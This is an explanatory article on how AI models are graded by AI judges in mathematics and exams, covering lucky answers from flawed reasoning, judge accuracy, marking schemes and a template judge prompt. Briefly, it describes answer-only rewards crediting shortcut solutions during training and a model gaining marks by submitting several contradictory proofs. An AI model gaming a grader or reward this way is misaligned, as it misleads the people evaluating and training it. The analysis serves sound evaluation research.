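The human labels that Mang and colleagues collected fit this pattern. They cover 859 solutions with correct answers, written by two versions of their small model that were trained with different rewards. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 14% of the correct answers to MATH problems, 41% for AIME, 45% for the easier AMC competitions and 53% for OlympiadBench. These figures include harmless errors.

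The same paper's better-known figures cover leading models as of September 2025. Human annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the 32 questions are unusually easy to get right by luck. Mang and colleagues chose them because their small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of those correct answers had rested on flawed work. Each model also answered each question only once, so the true rate for GPT-5 on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%. The annotators noted that o4-mini's solutions were very terse, which may have inflated its rate. Newer models have since replaced all four.

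Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of over 5,000 AI-written proofs that expert judges marked right or wrong. For one part of it, they took problems from four competitions that normally check only the final answer, kept the solutions with correct answers, and had the judges mark the proofs. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. The two models scored similarly on final answers alone, so checking only the answers would have hidden the difference. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

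Part of that gap is probably judging error. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from how often two judges agreed that each judge gets about 5% of proofs wrong. If the judges reject 5% of valid proofs and accept 5% of invalid ones, a measured rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of about 3%, and 30% corresponds to about 28%. Judging error might then account for most of Gemini's losses but little of o3's.

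*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models on olympiad problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It looked for shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically, that replace the step a problem is meant to test. By the paper's count, shortcuts produced 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% from Kimi-K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the shortcut rate rose from 2.2% on textbook problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

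Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their panel of AI judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had cleared. With those error rates, it would flag 21% of solutions if 10% contained shortcuts, and it would undercount only if more than about 30% did. The false-alarm rate must be lower than 17% for some models, since the panel flagged only 11% of Kimi-K3's correct answers. Still, the figures for the best models could easily be too high.

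Lucky answers also occur outside mathematics and science. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, puts them at 8.7% of correct answers for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5. An AI judge again assigned the labels, and an author checked only a small sample.

Weaker judges can inflate the rate much more. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) audits 90 solutions with correct answers in which a small AI evaluator had flagged a step as wrong. The researchers read the first flagged step in each.

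| What the flagged step was | Solutions |
|---|---|
| A real error, never corrected | 32 |
| A real error that the solution later corrected | 8 |
| Correct reasoning | 21 |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 |
| Text garbled when software split the solution into steps | 12 |

In one real error, the solver discarded the origin as a meeting point of two circles that do meet there. In one false alarm, the solver had only substituted x = 4 into an expression. More than half of the evaluator's flags were false alarms, so using them to count lucky answers would give a figure that is far too high. The audit covered only flagged solutions, so it can't show how many bad steps the evaluator missed.

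Judges that rarely reject solutions cause the opposite problem by missing errors. The judge that rejected 38% of the correct solutions from Qwen2.5 approved 94.8% of those from small models released in 2026. When Taşaltı and colleagues changed a number in the middle of otherwise correct solutions, the same judge still accepted 98% of them, the same share as before the change. Some of those edits may have been harmless, since nobody checked whether later steps used the altered number. Even so, the low rejection rate for newer models may partly reflect errors the judge misses.

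### What the mark is for

A grader can treat a lucky answer in four ways. The table applies each of them to solution B.

| Policy | B's marks out of 6 | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 6 | checking only whether the answer is right |
| Answer mark only | 1, if the scheme reserves a mark for the answer | quick tests where answers are hard to guess |
| Marks for supported steps only | 1 or 2 | measuring understanding |
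| Zero | 0 | choosing solutions for others to copy |

**Certifying an answer.** If the grader already knows that the answer is 2, it can confirm B's answer without looking at the working. If nobody knows the answer, someone has to establish it. B's working doesn't do that, but a separate check can. Substituting 2 into the original equation shows that it is a solution, and there can't be another because the left-hand side increases with x.

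In one example from Ren and colleagues, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six of them multiplied to the right number. This match proves the answer is correct, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Ren and colleagues nevertheless count the method as a shortcut that verifies only that the candidate matches the product. The solution deserves full credit as a way of finding the primes, but much less as evidence of the number theory the problem was meant to test.

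When the goal is to measure understanding, marks for supported steps are the best choice. A score of zero discards information, because a solver may set a problem up correctly and do half of it before making an unjustified leap to the answer. Full credit rewards luck. A single mark for the right answer is a tolerable compromise, since a solver whose unsound work succeeds 10% of the time gains only a tenth of a mark per question on average.

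Examiners could also announce that shortcuts earn nothing. Ren and colleagues tried something similar by telling models not to use shortcuts and allowing them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. As the instructions became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. The second drop accounts for about two fifths of the lost accuracy, though Ren and colleagues describe that share as almost unchanged. A strict rule seems to discourage some properly derived solutions as well as correct answers reached by shortcuts.

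A lucky answer does more damage when marks are used as rewards to train a model, because training makes similar attempts more likely. In the hard case above, where only 10% of solutions are sound, 48.6% of the reward goes to unsound work if every right answer gets full credit. That share falls to 13.6% if lucky answers get one mark and sound ones get six.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives examples from a training run of right answers reached through bad steps. In one, a reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculated her speed as 60 − 90 = −30 pages an hour, dropped the minus sign, and correctly concluded that she needed 4 more hours. In another, the model had to find the number that doesn't round to 65.14. It wrote that 65.141 rounds to "65.1 or 65.15", made similar remarks about the other options, and picked the right one. A reward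 that depends only on the answer gives both solutions the same score, although the first contains a sign slip and the second has no real argument.

Giving zero to every flagged solution would stop rewarding lucky answers, but it requires a good judge. With the small evaluator in the 2025 audit, 50 of the 90 solutions would have scored zero because of a step that was correct. A more careful policy would give zero only when the judge can name the step that fails and explain why the answer no longer follows. Mang and colleagues instead trained a separate model to score reasoning against a marking scheme.

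### Right answers with no explanation

An unexplained "x = 2" is no evidence of a bad method, unlike B's working, which is evidence that B used a false rule.

There is a good argument for giving full credit to a bare answer that is hard to guess. If unsound work reaches the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, then fewer than 1% of correct answers are lucky, even on problems where 90% of the work is unsound. Mathematicians also often see that something is true before they can say why, and a test that gives no credit for this fails to measure a real ability. A language model that gives no explanation may still have computed its answer. When Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59, the computation was sound, but Claude's written explanation described a different one.

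No one writes down every step. A proof that justified each line of algebra would be unreadable, and experts leave out more than beginners because more is routine to them. Under the rules Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges, a proof that skips a step that follows without much thought loses about one point out of seven and still passes.

The main problem with the argument from probability is that answers that look hard to guess may not be hard for a model to guess. Mang and colleagues' small model often had the right answer among its 64 top-ranked answers before it had worked through any steps. Intuition is a good reason to give credit for an answer, but not for a proof, especially when the problem states the conclusion in advance.

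A grader can assume that a step is routine for this solver only if the rest of the work suggests it. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obviously so, or that outlined a method but left out the heavy algebra. They had to assume that the model couldn't derive a step it had called trivial. This rule is strict, but the models had been clearly told not to skip steps. Without such instructions, it would be fairer to give the solver the benefit of the doubt, as some instructors do.

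When the grader can ask another question, changing the numbers and checking whether the answer is still right is better than guessing what the solver knew. If unsound work succeeds 10% of the time and sound work 95%, and each version is an independent test, the unsound share in the hard case falls from 48.6% after one correct answer to about 1% after three in a row. The suspected false rule must fail on the new versions, as B's does when the right-hand side of the equation is 5 instead of 2.

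## Setting up the judge: reference solutions, marking schemes and instructions

A model's accuracy as a judge depends on the material and instructions it receives. When OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, marked competition proofs with only the problem for reference, its marks were off by an average of 1.68 points out of 7. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme cut this error to 0.96.

### What the judge sees

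Both figures come from ProofBench, a test set that Ma and colleagues built to compare judges. It contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models each wrote one proof per problem, and experts marked all 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Six judges then marked the proofs with neither aid, one, or both. The table shows each judge's mean absolute error (MAE).

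| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Without either, all six judges gave too many marks, with o3 averaging 0.92 too many. With both, o3's average bias was almost zero, but the other five still gave too many marks.

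Those five did better with the scheme alone than with both aids, probably partly because the instructions differed. Ma and colleagues told judges with only a scheme to follow it exactly, but told judges with both aids to treat the scheme as advice. When they tried a stricter wording with both aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error fell from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27, which closed at least half the gap with their scheme-only results. But o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.10, about the same as with the scheme alone. Once a judge has a scheme, a reference solution seems to add little, which makes sense because a model wrote each scheme from the reference solution.

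The error of 0.96 also depends on the judge and the experts using the same scheme. o3's error rose to 1.16 when it used a new scheme generated by the same model and prompt as the original, and to 1.20 when it used a scheme it had written itself. The error is likely to be closer to these figures when a judge is compared with marks that people gave under a different scheme.

Running the judge several times and combining the marks helps a little. With both aids, o3's average error was 0.98 for a single run, averaged over five runs, and 0.93 when each proof received the median of its five marks. Using the mean instead gave an error of 0.94, but put only 70% of marks within one point of the experts', compared with 78% for the median. For example, if the experts gave 7 and the five runs gave 7, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the median of 6 is within one point but the mean of 5.8 is not.

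Repeated grading doesn't remove a consistent bias, and even the median mark agreed with the experts' final marks less often than the experts had agreed with each other. But the experts could consult an AI-generated assessment before deciding on a mark, which may have brought their marks closer together.

### Why progress is harder to judge than correctness

A judge only has to find one failed step to reject a proof, but to decide whether the proof deserves 1 mark or 4, it has to know how much of a complete argument the proof contains, and so how someone could finish it.

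In the olympiad problem about a polynomial with a nonreal root, the scheme gives 3 marks to a solver who reduces the problem and then shows that two of the smaller polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position. A judge without the rest of the proof can't tell that this shared zero is nearly half the solution, and may find a page of correct algebra that leads nowhere just as promising. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the judge has to determine whether the solver's approach can work, and that being able to solve the problem some other way isn't enough for this.

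The marks that o3 gave in ProofBench fit this explanation. Without the aids, it gave an average of 1.7 more marks to proofs worth 0 to 2 and 0.8 fewer to proofs worth 5 to 7, so its marks moved towards the middle of the scale. Ma and colleagues also found that it was more generous without the aids on problems it couldn't solve itself, by 1.4 marks. Hard problems also tend to get worse proofs, so this doesn't show that being unable to solve a problem causes the over-marking.

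The aids matter even when most proofs deserve a 0, as about 70% did in a smaller test with proofs by two weak models. In that test, o3 had an error of 0.49 with both aids and 1.76 with neither.

Some of the over-marking probably comes from differences in marking conventions rather than mistakes about the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues gave their judge a general scale on which 2 means minor progress, 3 partial progress and 4 substantial progress, but Olympiad graders often give such proofs 0 or 1. A judge that hasn't been given this convention could assess a proof's mathematics perfectly and still give it 3. A problem-specific scheme corrects that as well.

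Judges also sometimes accept a bad proof. Without the aids, o3 called one proof for a 2022 Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it 7. With the aids, it noticed that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof 1. Among the 20 proofs whose marks differed most with and without the aids, 80% looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental error.

### Dividing the work into five steps

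Mahdavi and colleagues built RefGrader to give the judge the knowledge it lacks of possible routes to a solution. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of AI-written proofs. One was the balanced MathArena set of 2025 olympiad solutions. The other had 90 solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlists, which they graded themselves.

Their baseline was a single pass, in which the judge read the problem and the proof, listed the errors and gave a mark out of 7. Its MAE on the MathArena set was 2.32, worse than the 1.87 from giving every proof the average mark. On the shortlist set, the two figures were 1.76 and 1.68. The judge ranked the proofs in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.60 with the human marks, but it almost never gave less than 3.

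RefGrader replaces the single pass with five steps, each a separate call to the model:

1. **Cluster.** The model sorts reference solutions, which the researchers collected from an online forum, into groups that take a similar approach.
2. **Match.** It picks the group closest to the solution it has to mark.
3. **Analyse.** It breaks the chosen reference solution into main steps, each built around a key idea, and smaller steps within them.
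4. **Build a rubric.** It divides the 7 marks among the main steps and sets rules for the smaller ones.
5. **Grade.** It looks for errors in the solution and for contradictions with the reference, then uses the rubric to decide the mark.

A contradiction between the solution and the reference reveals an error that the judge may not be able to find directly. If the reference proves that a quantity is positive and the solution concludes that it is negative, at least one step of the solution must be wrong.

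Matching also addresses a weakness of schemes that divide the marks among the steps of one official solution, because a solver who takes another known route gets a rubric built around that route. Matching doesn't help a solver with a completely new idea unless the rubric is flexible.

The full system had three variants. One gave more marks to steps that are hard to think of. Another gave marks for milestones, which are intermediate results that a solver could prove in any way. The third combined the two.

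| Method | MathArena MAE | MathArena QWK | Shortlist MAE | Shortlist QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matched reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Five steps, plain | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Five steps, weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Five steps, milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Five steps, both | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

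As in ProofBench, most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. On the MathArena set, a matched reference solution on its own reduced the error by only 0.05. The combined variant did worse than either part alone, perhaps because the difficulty of a step depends on the particular solution, while milestones don't. Nobody tested the system without the matching step, so that step's contribution is unknown.

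The errors on the shortlist proofs look slightly larger than they should because the researchers graded those proofs from 1 to 4 and then converted the grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7. A judge that gives a worthless proof 0 is therefore off by one mark.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the solution, so a grader can run them once per problem and store the results instead of making all five calls for every solution. The extra computation doesn't explain the gains, since averaging repeated single passes brought no consistent improvement. Averaging across four different versions of the workflow, however, reduced the error on the shortlist set to 1.11.

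Extra grading steps don't always make a judge more accurate. Ma and colleagues had a judge first decide whether a proof was right and list its errors, then give a mark in a second pass. This reduced o4-mini's marking error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking a judge to reflect on its first mark made little difference. These judges already had a marking scheme, so the extra passes gave them no new information, whereas RefGrader's extra steps produced the scheme.

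### How much difference one sentence can make

An examiner who finds a judge too generous might tell it to be strict. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on two university computer-science exams. The computer vision exam had 570 students and was marked out of 35, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and was marked out of about 65. Two people had marked every script, and they differed by an average of 2.61 marks on the first exam and 5.13 on the second.

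The judges received the question, the marking scheme, a reference solution and the student's code. The normal prompt described the judge as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". A harsher version instead described the judge as harsh and told it to give the minimum defensible mark for anything incomplete, buggy or different from the scheme. It also included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

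On the first exam, this preamble made 14 of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, too inaccurate to use. The researchers set the limit for usable grading at an average error of 8 marks, about three times the human gap. Three of the 14 more or less stopped grading, with two giving an average of 0.00 out of 35 and the third giving 0.56.

Habibullah and colleagues then tested the sentences separately on three models and found that the rules about credit caused the damage, not the tone. The harsh description alone changed the error by less than two marks. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the models stop grading and raised the third model's error to 12.92. The sentence about minimum marks raised the third model's error more, to 15.55. When the researchers described the judge as fair but kept the other two sentences, one of the models that had stopped grading still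 had an error of 25.05.

In a sense the models were following their instructions. But nobody ran the students' code, so a judge had to guess from reading it whether it worked. The marking scheme also awarded partial credit, which the preamble forbade. Some models handled this conflict inconsistently. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros came with a written explanation that listed partial credit.

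A similar rule in mathematics would give no partial credit when the final answer is wrong. Solution A, with its wrong sum, would drop from 5 marks out of 6 to 0. Solution B would keep its 1 or 2 marks, because its false rule happens to give the right answer.

On the second exam, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better, because 15 of the 17 had been giving too many marks under the normal prompt. If a judge over-marks everyone by 9, a harsh instruction that takes off 8 reduces the error to 1, but the same instruction gives an unbiased judge an error of 8.

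Commercial models coped better. The table gives the MAE of four of them.

| Judge | First exam, normal | First exam, strict | Second exam, normal | Second exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |

Under the strict preamble, all of them got worse on both exams, but none left the usable range. On the first exam, GPT-5.5's gap rose from slightly below the human gap of 2.61 to well above it. The researchers compared judges with the average of two people's marks, which is an easier test than comparing them with each marker separately, so a gap below 2.61 doesn't make GPT-5.5 better than a human marker. In the fairer test against each marker, GPT-5.5 with the normal prompt was about as good as a person, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was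 better.

With enough marked scripts, training can make a judge much less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams. On students the models hadn't seen, their errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 marks on the first exam and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the second. Three harsh preambles then changed the error by at most 0.32 marks. Training on one exam helped with the other, but much less than training on both.

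### Generous instructions

A judge can also start out too harsh. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared two grading policies on 28 scripts from a seven-question undergraduate exam in discrete mathematics. The baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy gave credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was poor.

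All six judges came closer to the human marks under the liberal policy. Their average error per question fell from 2.22–2.52 marks to 1.87–2.11. Their error on the whole exam fell by 3 to 5 marks, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 12.66 to 8.00. An error of 8 marks is still large, because the human totals covered a range of only about 30.

The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell at the same time, from 0.58 to 0.34. The model may have become more accurate on average but worse at telling strong students from weak ones. However, with only 28 scripts, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.78, which includes 0.34. For three of the other judges, the correlation changed by 0.03 or less.

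The study also favours the liberal policy somewhat, because Sapkota and Murshed added it after seeing that the baseline was too harsh in preliminary marking. They had only one set of human marks, so they could not estimate how far two people would differ.

The ProofBench experiments show the same kind of shift on a smaller scale. Stricter wording lowered the average mark given by o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by similar amounts, 0.30 to 0.37. This helped o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been over-marking, but hurt o3, which had been unbiased. Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need more prescriptive instructions, but the difference in starting bias may be enough to explain the result. The stricter wording also made all three judges slightly worse at ranking the proofs for each problem.

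It therefore seems better to measure a judge's bias on human-marked scripts before changing how strict it is. If the bias is about the same for all scripts, subtracting it from the marks is safer than adding a sentence to the instructions, since the effect of that sentence is hard to predict. If the judge is too generous only to bad proofs, as o3 was, it needs a better marking scheme.

### What a recent judge prompt covers

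*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena team marked AI-written proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the marking schemes, and the team rewrote most of them by hand because several were too rigid. Small problems in the schemes' wording still misled the judges and were a major cause of disagreement with the human marks.

Three judges marked each proof and could run code to check calculations. When their marks were close, the system took the lowest. Otherwise each judge saw all three assessments and marked the proof again, and the system took the lowest new mark. The team chose the lowest mark because, in its experience, AI judges are too generous. If the three judges' errors are independent, with a typical size of one mark, the lowest is on average about 0.85 marks below what a single judge would give. Taking the lowest mark from three unbiased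 judges would therefore make the grading too harsh.

Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% of the marks after human review. The three-judge system gave them 46.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone 66.1%, and GPT-5.4 alone 47.0%. On these proofs, GPT-5.4 alone did as well as the panel. The human reviewers had read the judges' explanations, so their marks weren't fully independent of the judges'.

The MathArena judge is given a marking scheme but no reference solution. Its prompt ranks mathematical validity first, then any constraints in the problem, then the scheme. The prompt also contradicts itself, first telling the judge to follow the scheme and later calling the scheme advisory. This seems worth fixing, given how a conflicting sentence affected the open models.

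The prompt handles alternative methods well with its instruction to match each step to the checkpoint that plays the same logical role. But some valid solutions have no matching steps. For the equation log₂(x) + log₂(3x − 4) = 2, a solver could check that x = 2 works and note that there is no other solution because the left-hand side increases with x. This argument is complete, but it uses no law of logarithms, no quadratic and no rejected root, so a judge going through the checkpoints one by one could give it 0 out of 6.

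The prompt forbids the judge from automatically penalizing a solution for omitting something in the marking scheme, and recommends cautious partial credit for plausible but poorly justified claims. It doesn't tell the judge who the solver is, although a step that is routine for an olympiad contestant may not be routine for a beginner.

Judging instructions cover abandoned attempts in less detail. Before judging, a model rewrites each proof in a standard style and must keep any passage where the solver changes course, but the judge has no rule for marking those passages. Under Ma and colleagues' instructions for writing marking schemes, the judge marks only the best of several proofs, with a suggested cap on the score, such as 5 out of 7, if the proofs contradict each other. Without the cap, a model could gain marks by writing several contradictory proofs and leaving the judge to choose the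 best.

The prompt also has no general rule on follow-through credit. It allows credit for correct intermediate reasoning when the final answer is wrong. In geometry proofs that rely on long calculations, a solution loses all the marks for the calculation if it contains one mistake that invalidates the conclusion, or two minor ones. That may suit an olympiad, but it would be very harsh in a school exam.

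### A template instruction

The template below keeps the best parts of the MathArena prompt and fills these gaps. The wording is untested, so users should first try it on scripts that two people have marked.

You are marking a solution by [type of solver] to the problem below. Use the marking scheme as follows.

1. First decide whether the solution contains a complete and valid argument. If it does, give full marks whatever the method, less any deduction the scheme lists for harmless slips.
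2. If it does not, match each correct step to the checkpoint that does the same job. Ignore differences in order, notation and choice of lemma.
3. Ignore any attempt that the solver clearly abandons, unless later work depends on it. If several attempts remain, mark only the best one. If they contradict each other, also apply the scheme's cap for contradictions.
4. Do not deduct marks for a missing step if the solver's method does not need it or if it is routine for this type of solver. If the argument needs the step and it is not routine, withhold the marks for it.
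5. After an error in a calculation, check later steps against the solver's own result. Give marks for steps that are correct given that result, unless the error made them much easier or the result is absurd. If a proof depends on a false claim, apply the scheme's cap instead.
6. Penalise each flaw once, even if it affects several checkpoints.
7. Quote the line that earns or loses each mark. Do not give credit for reasoning that is not on the page.
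8. List the marks for each checkpoint, the errors, and any deduction or cap that applies. Say if the case needs a human marker.

A program, rather than the judge, can add the marks and apply the deductions and caps. This prevents the judge from listing partial credit in its explanation and then returning a total of zero.

Under the six-mark scheme for the logarithm equation, rule 1 gives full marks to the solver who uses the fact that the left-hand side is increasing. Solutions A and B keep their earlier marks. But if B's solver had crossed out the false rule and started again correctly, the judge would ignore the first attempt under rule 3 and give the solution all 6 marks.

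## Which errors AI judges over-penalise and under-penalise

A judge whose marks are right on average can still misjudge particular kinds of error. ProofGrader, the five-run o3 judge from Ma and colleagues, has an average bias close to zero only because its over-marking and under-marking cancel out. It scored 10.8% of the olympiad proofs more than one mark too high and 12.2% more than one mark too low.

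Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' mark by two or more. They give an example of each kind of mistake they found but don't report how often each occurred.

### Arguments that look complete

ProofGrader sometimes gave a proof high marks because the proof's layout matched the marking scheme. One example is o3's solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad (APMO). The solution had the expected sections and lemmas, and several of its steps were correct, but it made a mistake in rewriting a key condition and wrongly concluded that a whole range of values for two numbers always satisfies the condition.

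Sophisticated methods can have the same effect. For a 2023 APMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an elaborate argument using a "height function" but never checked that the paths in its construction don't cross or that the ordering it defines is consistent. Without these checks, the argument is a detailed outline rather than a proof.

A judge may also treat a false claim as a true one that lacks a proof. DeepSeek-R1's solution to Problem 3 of the 2024 APMO depends on a function f(s, t) never being negative. It is negative for some values, so the argument fails, but ProofGrader gave partial credit as if the solver had only left out a justification. A false claim usually requires a new argument, not just the few extra lines that might be enough to prove a true one. Testing some values would have exposed the error, which is a good reason to let judges run code.

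Judges also read too much into short school answers. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 real answers from high-school exams. One question asked when a sequence is geometric, meaning each term is the same multiple of the one before, and then asked for a sum. One student assumed the sequence was geometric, wrote a few equations, ended with "a = 1" and left the second part blank. Gemini 3 Pro praised this as an efficient alternative method and gave it 7 marks out of 14, while the human expert gave it 1.

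In another script, the student had a triangle with B = 60°, b = 3 and a + c = 6, and wrote that a = b = c = 3 by the law of cosines. The student left out the short derivation: 9 = a² + c² − ac = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9 and a = c = 3. Gemini credited the student with these steps and gave full marks. The expert gave 9 out of 14 because the scheme also required the student to rule out an invalid choice of conditions and state that the triangle is unique.

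### Follow-through credit that goes too far

Gemini's largest error on the school scripts came from follow-through credit. A student simplifying a function f(x) replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The student then had to find f(0), the period and the intervals where f increases, and prove an inequality. Gemini identified the mistake but still gave 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2.

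Some of the credit Gemini gave is defensible. The right and wrong expressions are both zero at x = 0 and repeat at the same interval, so the error doesn't affect f(0) or the period. But the student proved the inequality for the wrong function, which happened to have the same minimum, −1/2. That doesn't prove it for the right function, so Gemini gave the proof marks for an invalid method.

The marking scheme was also stricter than those of most exam boards. Its marks were cumulative, so a student earned each mark only if every step up to that point was correct. The instructions given to the judge, Gemini, explained this, but it gave follow-through credit anyway. An International Baccalaureate examiner might have given more than 2 marks, but probably not 11.

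*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the judge's generosity is easier to defend. A handwritten solution used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two charged plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1 because the wrong distance invalidated the field and the resulting acceleration. If the solver divided the voltage by the distance, as is usual, both results come out about 6% too small. This looks like a copying slip in a sound method, so 4 seems closer than 1 to what most exam boards would give. Donaldson and colleagues note that other human markers might have used different criteria.

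Judges did much better when a step was missing. In a relativity question, one solution left out a required change of reference frame and showed no partial working for it. Every model gave it 7 marks out of 13 and divided them among the parts in the same way.

### Good work marked too low

ProofGrader often deducted marks for abandoned attempts. On Problem 2 of the 2023 APMO, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations and a false claim, then started again and found a valid solution. Human experts mark the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also counted the early errors. Ma and colleagues say this can bring a fully correct proof's score close to zero. This is a serious weakness in a judge of AI-written proofs, because language models often try a wrong approach before finding the right one.

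ProofGrader could also treat a harmless slip as if it made every later step invalid. For a 2023 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem, o3 gave a valid proof using coordinates but mislabelled one point. ProofGrader treated the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified, although a human reader could correct the label and carry on. Penalising the same flaw twice has a similar effect, and led to a score of 0 for the Putnam solution discussed earlier.

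AI judges can be both too harsh and too lenient on geometry proofs because each result tends to depend on the one before. ProofGrader accepted one proof that relied on the wrong assumption that a transformation turns circles into circles, and gave too low a mark to another that left out a routine angle equality.

Teachers often let students skip routine steps, but an AI judge may mark the omissions as gaps. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this in *When LLMs Help*, using an undergraduate course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI judge each marked the same 30 submissions for a five-part proof problem. The judge was three copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. Two copies each chose a level from the marking scheme, and the third picked the better choice.

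| Part | Two assistants agreed | Judge and graduate assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% |

When the two assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. The judge usually found real mistakes but chose a lower level for them than the assistants did. It also took marks off for skipped steps that the course allowed, and for methods that differed from the instructor's, although its instructions said solutions didn't have to match.

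Two graders can find the same gap in a solution and reasonably choose different levels. In a sample scheme from the course, a solution with all the main ideas but "minor (but non-trivial)" problems in its logic gets 6.5 marks out of 8, while one that makes significant progress without fully solving the problem gets 5.

A pilot test supports the claim that the judge was harsher than the human grader. On long proofs without mistakes, the judge chose the same level as the human only 52% of the time. Agreement rates alone don't show which grader was harsher, but if the human gave these proofs the top level, the judge must have given a lower level whenever they disagreed.

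The sharp drop in part E is harder to explain. The later parts depended on earlier ones, and the judge could see the earlier work, so it may have penalised the same mistakes again. Mahinpei and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

### Four judges on real exam scripts

The school study gives the clearest comparison between AI judges and a second human marker. Its 224 handwritten answers, 16 per problem, cover 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers removed those whose transcription errors might have affected the marks. For comparison, Mao and colleagues had several small language models answer the same problems in the role of a high-school student. Human experts marked both sets of answers, and the AI judges received a reference solution with marks for each step.

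The table gives each judge's mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared gap between its mark and the expert's, and the share of marks that matched exactly.

| Judge | MSE, students | MSE, machine-written | Exact match, students | Exact match, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 33.9% | 51.6% |
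| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 25.9% | 37.4% |

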